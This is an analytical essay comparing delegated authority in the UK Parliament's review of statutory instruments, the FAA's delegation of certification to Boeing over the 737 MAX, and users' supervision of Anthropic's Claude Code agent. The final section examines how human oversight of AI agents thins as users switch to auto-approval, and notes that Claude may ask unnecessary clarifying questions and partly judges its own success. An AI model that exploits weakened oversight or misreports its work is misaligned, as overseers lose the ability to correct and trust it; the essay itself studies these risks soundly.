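In Britain, as in Michigan, most rules that come before the legislature take effect unless legislators object in time. Acts of Parliament often outline a policy and let a minister fill in the details later, usually in a statutory instrument, a document with the force of law. Recent instruments have covered sanctions on Iran, firearms fees and charges for social care.

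Members of Parliament (MPs) have to review more than 1,000 instruments a year, according to the Hansard Society's *Evidence to the House of Commons Modernisation Committee* (2025). The society, a research charity, persistently criticises the system but considers delegated rules indispensable because Parliament could not practically pass an act for every change.

### Two procedures

The act that grants a power usually also sets how Parliament will review its use, often years before a minister writes the instrument. Under the negative procedure, an instrument becomes law when the minister signs it and remains law unless either House votes to annul it within 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, an instrument normally needs the approval of both Houses.

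Vangimalla and West (2022), in *Living on a prayer (motion)*, counted 904 negative instruments in the 2019–21 session, 65% of the total. MPs debated eight of them, only three within the 40 days.

Affirmative instruments get far more debates but little scrutiny. In the Commons, a committee of about 17 MPs usually debates the instrument for up to 90 minutes, on a motion that only takes note of it. The whole House votes later, normally without further debate. In 2016–17, ministers laid 172 affirmative instruments. According to UK Parliament's *Sessional Returns*, committees considered 150 and the full House considered 10.

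Vangimalla and West also measured how long the debates lasted in 2019–21:

| Median length of debate | Commons | Lords |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative instruments (debate required) | 20 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Negative instruments (debate requested) | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |

In the Commons, 37 of the affirmative debates lasted ten minutes or less. An uncontroversial instrument may need no more time than that, and negative instruments are debated only when somebody objects to them. The short debates are therefore weak evidence of approval fatigue, though compulsory debates do put MPs in much the same position as people who must approve each routine step an AI agent takes.

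The stronger criticism is that MPs cannot shift debating time to the instruments they want to debate. In early 2023, two contentious negative instruments were before MPs, one on trade between Great Britain and Northern Ireland and the other blocking a Scottish law on gender recognition. The Hansard Society's *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* reports that the deadline for overturning them passed before the Commons had debated either.

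### Why the Commons almost never rejects an instrument

The Commons has rejected six negative instruments since 1946, according to the Hansard Society's *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*. Four of those votes came in 1951, when governments had very small majorities, and the last was in 1979.

Lord Judge, a former head of the English judiciary, gave a wider count in a 2016 lecture. He found that one House or the other had rejected 17 of about 170,000 instruments since 1950, or one in 10,000, according to Hodder Education Magazines' *The dangers of delegated legislation*. That somewhat exaggerates the rarity, because his total probably includes many instruments that Parliament had no chance to reject. It averages about 2,600 a year, more than twice the number MPs now review. If Parliament could have rejected only 1,000 a year, the rate would still be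 about one in 4,000.

Parliament rejects few instruments, perhaps because ministers write acceptable rules. But it also generally cannot amend them, so ministers can make rules that differ considerably from what most MPs want. Suppose a licence costs £20, most MPs think it should cost £50, and the minister proposes £70. The proposal is £20 too high for them and the existing fee is £30 too low, so they accept £70. If they could amend the instrument, they would set the fee at £50.

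Rejecting a negative instrument is harder still, because it is often already in force. The government also controls most of the Commons timetable, so an MP who objects to a minister's rule usually needs the government's help to get a debate. The Leader of the Opposition can often negotiate one, but other MPs rarely can. In 2019–21, only one debate followed a motion from anyone other than the Leader of the Opposition. After 40 days, MPs can only ask for the instrument to be revoked, and the legal effect of a successful motion to do so is untested.

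This is good evidence for the sixth mechanism, in which authority is harder to take back than to grant. The Commons can annul an instrument by a simple majority, unlike Congress when it faces a veto, but the government normally holds that majority and controls the timetable.

The evidence that the number of instruments has outgrown Parliament's ability to review them is more mixed. Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, lists 180 affirmative and 947 negative instruments for the 1983–84 session, about as many as now, though sessions vary in length. The Hansard Society argues that the subjects have become more complex while the procedures have barely changed since 1946. It also says the Commons spends much less on checking legislation than on its policy committees or on financial scrutiny. This suggests that the Commons has reviewed instruments weakly for decades, not that it has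 recently lost staff or skill, or come to trust ministers more.

Brexit brought a sudden surge in instruments. By early 2019 ministers had laid 442 to prepare British law for leaving the European Union, and 245 of them were affirmative. The Hansard Society's *In the rush to prepare for Brexit parliamentary scrutiny will suffer* reports that the Commons had debated, or scheduled debates on, only 52% of the affirmative ones, which left nearly 120 with no debate scheduled.

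### Committees that read everything

Specialist committees, mostly in the House of Lords, do the detailed scrutiny. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee examines the powers that bills would give to ministers. Once ministers use those powers, the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, with members from both Houses, checks the technical and legal quality of the resulting instruments. The Lords' Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee examines the policy of every instrument that either House could debate and alerts the Lords to the important ones.

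That last committee has ten members and a staff of five, three of them advisers. With about 1,000 instruments a year, each adviser would have more than 300 to cover. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) flags three instruments, including one on a database of private landlords' properties, and includes shorter notes on ten others.

By June 2026, UK Parliament's procedure database had recorded the committee considering an instrument 6,596 times. According to separate lists in the database, the committee flagged 392 instruments, or about 6%, as politically or legally important and made no comment on 3,696. The 6% is approximate because the lists end a few months apart and the committee can flag instruments for other reasons.

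The committee cannot stop or change an instrument, but it can sometimes get the government to change a practice. In 2026, a Home Office error led the committee to examine a power to issue "concessions" outside the immigration rules. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Twelfth Report* explains that the Home Secretary can use concessions to change how the rules apply without telling Parliament. The committee wrote to the Home Office, which agreed to notify Parliament in future. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office to notify Parliament of future immigration rules concessions*, the committee still finds the scrutiny "unsatisfactory".

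Other problems recur. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Peers raise concerns over Government curbing of parliamentary scrutiny*, the committee complained in its report on the 2021–22 session that the government had curtailed scrutiny and failed to provide information on the effects of its legislation. Parliament relies on departments to explain their own instruments, which is a mild form of the fifth mechanism. The Hansard Society points out that departments face no penalty for explaining them badly.

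Members of the Lords can act on a warning more easily than MPs. The Lords usually finds time for a motion against an instrument, and its members can propose a motion of regret, which criticizes an instrument without rejecting it. But they are unelected, and the government may question their right to block an instrument. After the Lords voted in October 2015 to delay changes to tax credits, the prime minister ordered a rapid review of how to secure the primacy of the Commons.

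### Sifting the Brexit rules

The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 gave ministers an unusual choice. When they used some of its powers to change former EU law, they could often pick the procedure themselves. To stop them from choosing the negative procedure for important changes, the act created a sift:

1. The minister lays a "proposed negative" instrument.
2. A committee in each House has ten sitting days to consider whether it should be affirmative instead.
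3. If either committee recommends the stricter procedure, the minister must accept or explain the refusal in writing.

The committees could only advise ministers. While the bill was going through Parliament, the Hansard Society's *Scrutiny of SIs* argued that their recommendations should be binding. According to the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *SLSC Sifting of proposed negatives* (2020), which the committee updated after a 2023 act extended the procedure, no minister had rejected a recommended upgrade. Having to explain a refusal in public may have deterred ministers, or the stricter procedure may have been too small a burden to be worth resisting.

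The UK Parliament's record lists 57 instruments that the Commons committee upgraded between 2018 and 2023, 49 of them before the end of 2019. The committee left 279 others on the negative procedure, so it upgraded about one in six. The Lords list has 53 upgrades.

Only 29 instruments appear on both lists. The Commons committee alone recommended upgrading another 28, and the Lords committee alone another 24. Some of this difference may be because one recommendation was enough, so the second committee had little reason to repeat it. Even so, either committee working alone would probably have missed some instruments that the other thought needed a vote.

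The two committees recommended a vote on 81 instruments that would otherwise have become law without one. It is much less clear whether this improved any of them. MPs still could not amend them, and moving them to a vote lengthened the queue for debates that were typically short. When Parliament was setting up the committee, the Hansard Society's *EU (Withdrawal) Act SIs* predicted that it would make little difference because it was being added to inadequate procedures. The society seems to have been right about the debates, though the committees changed ministers' choice of procedure more reliably than it had feared.

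The Commons sifting committee stopped existing when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Until the Commons replaced it, every instrument it would have sifted went through the affirmative procedure, the Leader of the House told MPs in February 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Scrutiny of European Statutory Instruments*, 2025). Losing the reviewer therefore led to more votes, whereas Congress's failure to review the Iran emergency left it in force. The committee's workload was small by then, at 11 instruments in the last session before the election. The Commons has since passed the job to its departmental committees, and in March 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed that one instrument could follow the negative procedure.

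### The Hansard Society's plan

The Hansard Society's *Proposals for a New System for Delegated Legislation* (2023) would replace the existing procedures with a single one. Ministers would normally lay every instrument in draft. A new office serving both Houses would analyse the drafts, and a joint committee of MPs and peers would then sort them into two groups. Most instruments would raise no issues and could become law at once. The rest would go to permanent Commons committees with expert staff, which could question ministers, officials and outside groups before any vote.

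MPs would still not rewrite the text of an instrument, but they could amend the motion to approve it, saying in ordinary language what the minister must change first. In the licence example, they could approve the new fee on condition that it was £50. The Lords could ask the Commons to think again without rejecting the whole instrument. Because sorting will sometimes go wrong, any member of either House would have 30 sitting days after an instrument became law to ask for it to be revoked, unless the full Commons had already debated and approved it.

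If ministers failed to supply the necessary documents, the joint committee could delay approval. The society says drafting should be taken more seriously because, in one week of the last Parliament, 35% of the instruments laid before both Houses contained errors and had to be withdrawn and laid again. That week may well have been an extreme case.

These proposals deal directly with the all-or-nothing vote and the wasted debates. The Lords committee and the Brexit sift also show that a few people can read many instruments and pick some out. But a government with a majority could still vote down any condition it disliked. The society also wants Parliament and the government to agree on limits to what ministers may do by instrument, which would require the government to restrict its own power.

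### Speed and flexibility

Governments have a good case for delegating. Ministers used negative instruments to restrict travel during the Covid-19 pandemic and to tackle a shortage of lorry drivers, when waiting for a vote might have done harm. Sanctions and some taxes must take effect quickly so that people can't avoid them. Debating 1,000 instruments a year for 90 minutes each would also take 1,500 hours.

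Governments also want certainty. According to the Hansard Society's *Reflections on the Strathclyde Review*, the review that followed the tax credits vote was to consider how to bring "more certainty and clarity" to the passage of instruments. Officials and businesses find it harder to plan around a rule that Parliament might change late in the process.

The need for speed can justify letting an urgent rule take effect before a vote, but it does little to justify denying MPs a debate afterwards. The Hansard Society would keep an urgent procedure in which emergency instruments expire automatically after a set period. The ordinary procedure it proposes might save ministers time, since they would no longer have to attend debates on instruments that nobody disputes.

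### The position in 2025–2026

Parliament has made only small changes so far. A bill from Lord Thomas of Gresford, a Liberal Democrat, would allow conditional amendments to instruments. Westminster Brief's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill [HL]* lists the bill's last activity as July 2025, when it was awaiting its second reading in the Commons. In April 2026 a Lords committee proposed up to three extra hours on Tuesdays for debating delegated legislation, according to Westminster Brief's *Procedure and Privileges Committee* (2026). The extra time would help the House that already does the better job of scrutiny, but would not give it any new power over the text.

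Reviews of older rules are often late too. Many regulations require the responsible department to check within about five years whether they are working. Gibson (2026), in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, counts 40 overdue reviews in November, down from 47 in May. Gibson chairs the Regulatory Policy Committee, a watchdog that publishes each department's number of overdue reviews. Senior officials had promised to clear the backlog, but publishing the numbers has so far reduced it only modestly.

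Ministers can also make important changes through documents that Parliament does not review. Commencement regulations normally just set the date on which part of an act comes into force, but in 2026 the government used them to exclude people convicted of certain offences from the early release provisions of the Sentencing Act. The regulations were not laid before Parliament, so even a committee that reads every instrument laid there could not have flagged them. The Hansard Society's *Prisoner release* argues that if the exclusions are permanent, ministers should perhaps have to ask Parliament for approval again.

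## The US aviation regulator and Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, has few of a legislature's handicaps. Safety is its main job, it employs engineers, and it needs no vote to refuse to certify an aircraft. Yet in March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX when its engineers did not fully understand part of the aircraft's flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board.

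### From appointed engineers to whole companies

The FAA has delegated technical checks to people in the industry for more than half a century. It used to appoint them individually. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, but each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw their work. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which delegates to companies instead. Each company chooses and manages the employees who act for the FAA, known as designees. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

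One aim was to reduce the number of questions FAA specialists received from Boeing's designees. An international team of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), later explained in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that a designee with a problem first had to try to solve it inside Boeing. Designees could contact the FAA directly only to clarify one of its documented methods for showing that a design met the rules, and afterwards had to give Boeing's delegation unit a summary of the conversation. The FAA saved time but lost much of its contact with people who knew the aircraft well and were supposed to work on its behalf.

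The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and concentrate on whatever was new or critical to safety. In 2012 Congress told it to work with industry on complaints about certification. The FAA set up a committee, led by one of its managers and a Boeing official who worked on the delegation programme, and used the committee's advice in plans to expand delegation. By 2018, four US manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

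Several warnings preceded the FAA's certification of the MAX in March 2017. In 2013 batteries caught fire on two Boeing 787s, and accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had overlooked the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had not noticed. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA staff overseeing the programme often reported paperwork errors instead of safety problems. In February 2017 unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They argued that audits after certification were unlikely to find an unsafe feature before the aircraft was carrying passengers. The unions had an interest in protecting jobs, but their warning was specific and largely correct.

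### The 737 MAX, plan by plan

A manufacturer divides the work of certifying an aircraft into plans, each covering part of the design. The FAA can keep the final approval of a plan or delegate it to the company's designees. For the MAX, it delegated more and more of them:

| Date | Plans delegated to Boeing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | 28 of 87 | 32% |
| November 2016 | 79 of 91 | 87% |
| March 2017 | 91 of 91 | 100% |

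The first two rows come from the House committee and the last from The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. JATR puts the initial share somewhat higher, at about 40%. These figures count every plan equally regardless of risk, so they poorly measure how much safety-critical work the FAA gave up. But the delegated plans included those for flight controls and the stabilizer, which covered the software involved in the crashes, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

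### What the FAA knew about the software

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to pitch its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used data from only one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both fatal flights, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight.

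In June 2013 Boeing officials decided to present MCAS as a change to an existing system to keep regulators from requiring more pilot training. They described it only briefly in their first meetings with the FAA. Boeing also indicated that MCAS would rarely activate, so the FAA did not examine it in detail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

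During test flights in 2016, Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft's nose. A revised hazard assessment found that a malfunction could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond. Boeing assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. It did not send the assessment to the FAA. An earlier Boeing analysis had rated a sensor failure as potentially catastrophic but extremely unlikely. Boeing treated that analysis as an internal document, so the FAA did not see it either.

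The FAA at first kept the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated final approval to Boeing (Insurance Journal, 2020). The FAA engineer who recommended this did not know that Boeing had made the system more powerful. He had relied on an out-of-date safety assessment from Boeing, which wanted the FAA to delegate the approval. Another FAA official, who also did not know that MCAS had become more powerful, agreed to let Boeing remove it from the pilots' manual.

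Even a diligent FAA engineer would have struggled to understand MCAS from Boeing's certification documents. JATR found that the documents did not clearly explain how the system was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the aircraft's controls. Many were revisions of documents for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The FAA received important safety information only in summary and too late to influence the design.

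After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for countering an unwanted nose-down movement, and it let the MAX keep flying. In January 2019 it began its first detailed analysis of MCAS, which several of its engineers said gave them their first full picture of how the system worked. The second crash came two months later, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days after that. The inspector general later concluded that the FAA's response to the crashes had followed its usual process, which leaves much to engineers' judgement, according to HSToday.

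### Information, staff and will

The best-supported mechanism in this case is the FAA's dependence on its agent, Boeing, for information. Boeing's secrecy explains much of that dependence, but not all of it. The FAA's test pilots knew in 2016 that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but the agency's safety engineers did not. Someone at the FAA could have told them without Boeing's help.

A shortage of reviewers probably contributed. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, or one for every 33 Boeing designees. Of the 24 who were engineers, only six were senior. JATR counted two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little certification experience. The same office had to do the certification work that the FAA kept and oversee the work that it delegated. This is good evidence of a shortage, but it does not show that the FAA once had enough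 staff and then cut them.

The evidence that the FAA had lost skill is weaker. JATR could not establish how experienced most of the engineers were. The House committee thought FAA specialists would probably have recognized the danger if they had known how MCAS worked, which suggests they lacked information more than ability.

The House committee also blames complacency after years of safe flying, which would fit the idea that checking falls as trust grows. But the FAA had many reasons to distrust Boeing. By 2015 it was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against the company, mostly over known problems that Boeing had failed to correct or been slow to report. Some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had instead argued for Boeing's interests. A principal that adjusted its checks to its trust should have delegated less after this, but the FAA went from delegating a third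 of the MAX plans to delegating all of them.

The penalties were also too small to deter much. Boeing settled the investigations by paying $12 million, about 0.015% of its gross profit of more than $80 billion between 2010 and 2015, and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the extra penalty. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a penalty this small would deter a company only from lies that were worth very little to it.

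FAA managers seem to have sometimes preferred not to challenge Boeing. According to the House committee, they sided with the company against their own experts on rudder cable protection for the MAX and lightning protection for the 787. In a 2020 survey by an FAA contractor, 56% of aircraft certification staff said outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety. These are opinions, but certification staff are the people best placed to notice such influence.

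Designees faced pressure too. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". A whistleblower named Kucera described a similar conflict to the Senate Commerce Committee. He said he was responsible for testing General Electric engines on the FAA's behalf and also for getting them ready to pass.

### The case for delegation

The FAA could not do all this work itself. Even if Boeing's designees spent only a fifth of their time acting for the FAA, their work would equal that of 300 full-time staff, more than six times the number in the FAA office. Manufacturers' engineers also know their own aircraft better than any outsider can. Most aviation authorities delegate for these reasons, and JATR concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself make flying less safe, provided the regulator stays involved.

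Aviation also became much safer while the FAA was delegating. In 2018 the agency said that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines had one passenger death, although there were more than 10 million commercial flights a year. Any explanation of the MAX crashes has to account for the many safe aircraft that the same system had produced.

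However, the safety record is weaker evidence for delegation to whole companies. The 20-year period began before the FAA introduced this form of delegation, and better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control could account for much of the improvement. Most aircraft in service at any time are older designs, so years of good results are weak evidence that the regulator can still assess a new one. Both MAX crashes happened abroad, so the US figures do not include them.

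A further defence is that closer FAA involvement might have made no difference, because Boeing was withholding information, but JATR believed that the design of MCAS would probably have become safer if the FAA had taken part in certifying it. This judgement can't be tested, but it is plausible, because an engineer responsible for approving a system has reason to ask questions that its documents don't answer. Overall, the evidence counts against delegating new and critical systems to a company that controls what the regulator hears about them, but not against delegating familiar work.

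### The reforms of 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, and several of its provisions address the failures over MCAS directly. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the safety assessments that rely on them. (How well pilots keep up their manual flying skills is a separate question.)

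The act also gave the FAA the final say over who becomes a designee, which partly restored the pre-2005 arrangement. It banned company supervisors from interfering with designees and protected designees' right to speak to the FAA directly. It authorized money for the FAA to hire engineers and other specialists, including experts on software and on human factors (how people interact with machines). JATR had found very few human factors experts on the FAA's certification staff.

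The protection for designees seems to have helped only partly. In February 2021, soon after the act passed, the inspector general (DOT OIG) found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing's delegation unit still did not make its designees independent enough. Three years later, an expert panel that the act created reported that Boeing had reorganized the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs, which makes the legal right to call the regulator less useful to employees.

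More specialists would not have solved everything either, because the FAA still relied on Boeing's cooperation while deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA has, however, set up boards of experts to review some designs a second time. Union College lists one for the MAX's recertification and another for the new 777X.

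The FAA's Changed Product Rule lets a manufacturer update an old aircraft without reassessing the parts that the changes do not affect. The MAX was the thirteenth model of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. JATR found that the rule worked for individual changes but did not properly address their combined effect. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations that the inspector general made in 2021. According to the official record, two are still open, including one to update this rule.

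### The door plug

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug, which filled an unused exit, flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and not put back the four bolts that held it in place. The factory had no record of the removal.

This was a failure in manufacturing, whereas MCAS was a failure in design, and the FAA had already taken back one manufacturing check. Every new airliner needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery. Boeing used to issue these certificates, but the FAA took over the job for the MAX in 2019, so the Alaska Airlines aircraft had a certificate from the FAA. A final inspection is unlikely to reveal missing bolts behind a cabin wall, so taking back the final check did little good while the FAA was missing problems earlier in production.

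The FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. The inspector general's audit that October, DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), found that these processes were not effective. The FAA did not use data to decide what to audit, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), and its audits were not comprehensive. According to Flying's *DOT Audit*, it also lacked an effective system for overseeing individual Boeing factories. The FAA accepted all 16 recommendations. Nearly four years after the reform act, it had more power over designees but still inspected factories poorly.

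### Giving authority back

The clearest difference from the legislative cases is that the FAA recalled authority from Boeing far more easily than Congress could recall emergency powers from a president. The FAA took over issuing certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after persistent quality problems. It needed neither a new law nor Boeing's agreement, but its inspectors had to spend time checking finished aircraft.

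From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took turns issuing the certificates, switching each week. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing all of them for both models. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the two sides had been making similar findings. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said its inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in manufacturing, where the 2024 audit had found the FAA's oversight weak. By that summer the FAA had raised the production limit to 47 aircraft a month.

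Taking turns was a sensible way to test whether Boeing deserved the authority. It let the FAA compare Boeing's work with its own without relying on Boeing's account, and it kept FAA inspectors in practice in case they had to take over again. But it could not show whether both sides were missing the same defects. Boeing's staff also knew about the comparison, so they may be less careful now that it has ended.

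The authority that Boeing regained covers finished aircraft and leaves open who should approve new designs. In October 2026 the FAA certified the largest MAX, the 737-10, after years of delay (Holloway, 2026, *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*). Congress had exempted the model in 2022 from its own reform act's requirement for a modern cockpit alert system, on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. The long wait suggests that the FAA had become more willing to hold up a Boeing aircraft, but delay alone is weak evidence that its engineers now understand the designs better.

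## Anthropic and the users of its coding agents

Someone who uses an AI coding agent can stop approving its actions by changing a setting, whereas the FAA took more than three years to hand Boeing the last of the MAX's certification plans. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. By default it waits for permission before each action, but users can switch to full automatic approval.

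Anthropic's employees were among the first to use Claude Code. Before the agent's release as a research preview in February 2025, Claude, the company's AI model, wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to The State of AI, a website that covers the industry.

Most of the evidence in this case comes from Anthropic, which has usage logs that outsiders cannot see. The company also earns more when people delegate more, so its figures are most convincing when they reflect badly on it.

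### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the best data on users. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions gave it full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

That looks like the first mechanism, in which checking falls as trust grows, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced people about 9%, where a turn is the work between a person's message and the point where Claude stops. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each step in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and interrupt when something goes wrong.

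This is plausible, but the numbers are inconclusive. A newcomer can refuse an agent's request, which has much the same effect as interrupting it. If refusals don't count as interruptions, people may intervene less overall as they gain experience, even though they interrupt more. Many interruptions are also not corrections. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, and in 32% the person was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If newcomers and experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, experienced users correct the agent in about three turns out of 100 and newcomers in fewer than two. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

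The two groups may also differ in other ways. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the February report had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic does not report how many of the agent's mistakes each group catches, or whether people return to closer supervision after a bad experience. We would need one of these to tell a decay in oversight from a change in its method.

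Claude also works alone for longer than it used to, but mainly in the longest turns. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, a figure that changed little over several months. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that growing trust also contributed.

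Businesses also build their own agents on Claude, using Anthropic's programming interface. There, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic's main explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. That is surely right, but it means people check less where checking probably matters more. Anthropic's Peter McCrory, who studies AI and work, said in January 2026 that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks, and that human oversight is more valuable there, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

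The agent now starts some of the checking itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic trains Claude to do this and counts it as a form of oversight. It can help because the agent sometimes has evidence of trouble that the user has not seen. However, a user who waits for these questions depends on the agent to recognize its own mistakes, which is a version of the fifth mechanism, reliance on the agent's information. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

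### What a 93% approval rate means

People who keep permission requests switched on may still not read them. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a cybersecurity newsletter article, users approve 93% of requests. Approval fatigue could explain that rate, but so could careful reading if most requests are harmless.

Suppose a user receives 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful, and refuses 70. If she read them all carefully, she may have refused all 20 harmful ones and 50 others that she didn't want. If she refused 70 at random, she probably stopped one or two of the harmful ones. Her approval rate is 93% in both cases, so to find out whether she is reading the requests, someone has to know which ones she should have refused.

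Switching to automatic approval gives up very little protection if a user has already stopped reading what she approves, and it makes the lack of oversight clear. The switch matters more for a user who still reads, because approval comes before an action, while interruption usually comes after it has begun, when it may be too late. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in its sample of nearly a million.

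Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The British Parliament's short compulsory debates give this argument some support, but it also suits a company that sells agents. Anthropic would rather ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. This is a better question, and close to one about oversight capacity, but an inspector would find it much harder to answer than whether somebody clicked "approve".

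Software may also be an unusually easy case, because programmers can test code and compare versions before releasing it. Anthropic notes that people may be slower to move from approving to monitoring in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Nearly half of the actions in its sample were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

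### Delegation inside Anthropic

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and compared Claude Code transcripts from that month with those from February. It published the results in December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and recalled using it in 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. They preferred to hand over tasks that were low-stakes, boring or easy to check.

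Over the same months, employees were giving the agent more to do and saying less to it while it worked:

| Claude Code sessions at Anthropic | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions without human input (average) | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Messages from the person per session | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Share of sessions on new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share of sessions on design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

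Many employees said that they kept design and strategy for themselves, but that this limit was a "moving target". The last row suggests how it moved, although a larger share of sessions does not necessarily mean that people were handing over more of their design work. One engineer compared the process to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and eventually for the daily commute. This is incremental delegation, because the driver never decides to stop navigating.

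The reduction in supervision may have been sensible. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, its employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal should check a more reliable agent less. Masking, in which reviewers' corrections make an agent look better than it is, does not readily explain the improvement, because people were making fewer corrections. However, the evidence that Claude needed less supervision came partly from Claude, which judged from the transcripts whether each task had succeeded.

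### Worries about skill

Some of the engineers feared they were losing the ability to supervise Claude. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well requires people to check its work, and checking takes the coding skills they may lose by using it. One employee worried less about being unable to write code than about being unable to use AI safely.

The interviews suggest how the loss could happen. An engineer tracking down a difficult bug reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but learns from it how the whole system works. Claude can often go straight to the problem, in which case the engineer doesn't learn this. Some engineers who spent more time on tasks when they used Claude said they needed extra effort to understand code they had not written. Others used Claude only where they could follow everything it did.

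It can take experience to see the problem with an agent's clever-looking proposal. A security engineer described one of Claude's solutions as smart in a dangerous way, like an idea from a very talented junior colleague, and said that only someone with judgement and experience would have seen the problem. Junior staff may now have fewer chances to gain that experience from senior colleagues. One senior engineer said that juniors came to them with questions less often, although they learned faster and got better answers.

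Other employees were unconcerned. One admitted to losing skills but thought they could come back if needed. Another doubted that programming would ever again be done without AI, in which case some of the lost skills would not matter. Several compared the change to earlier ones, when software tools took over managing a computer's memory and most programmers lost their deep understanding of it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those tools follow fixed rules and programmers do not have to review their work line by line. A few engineers deliberately did some tasks without Claude to stay in practice.

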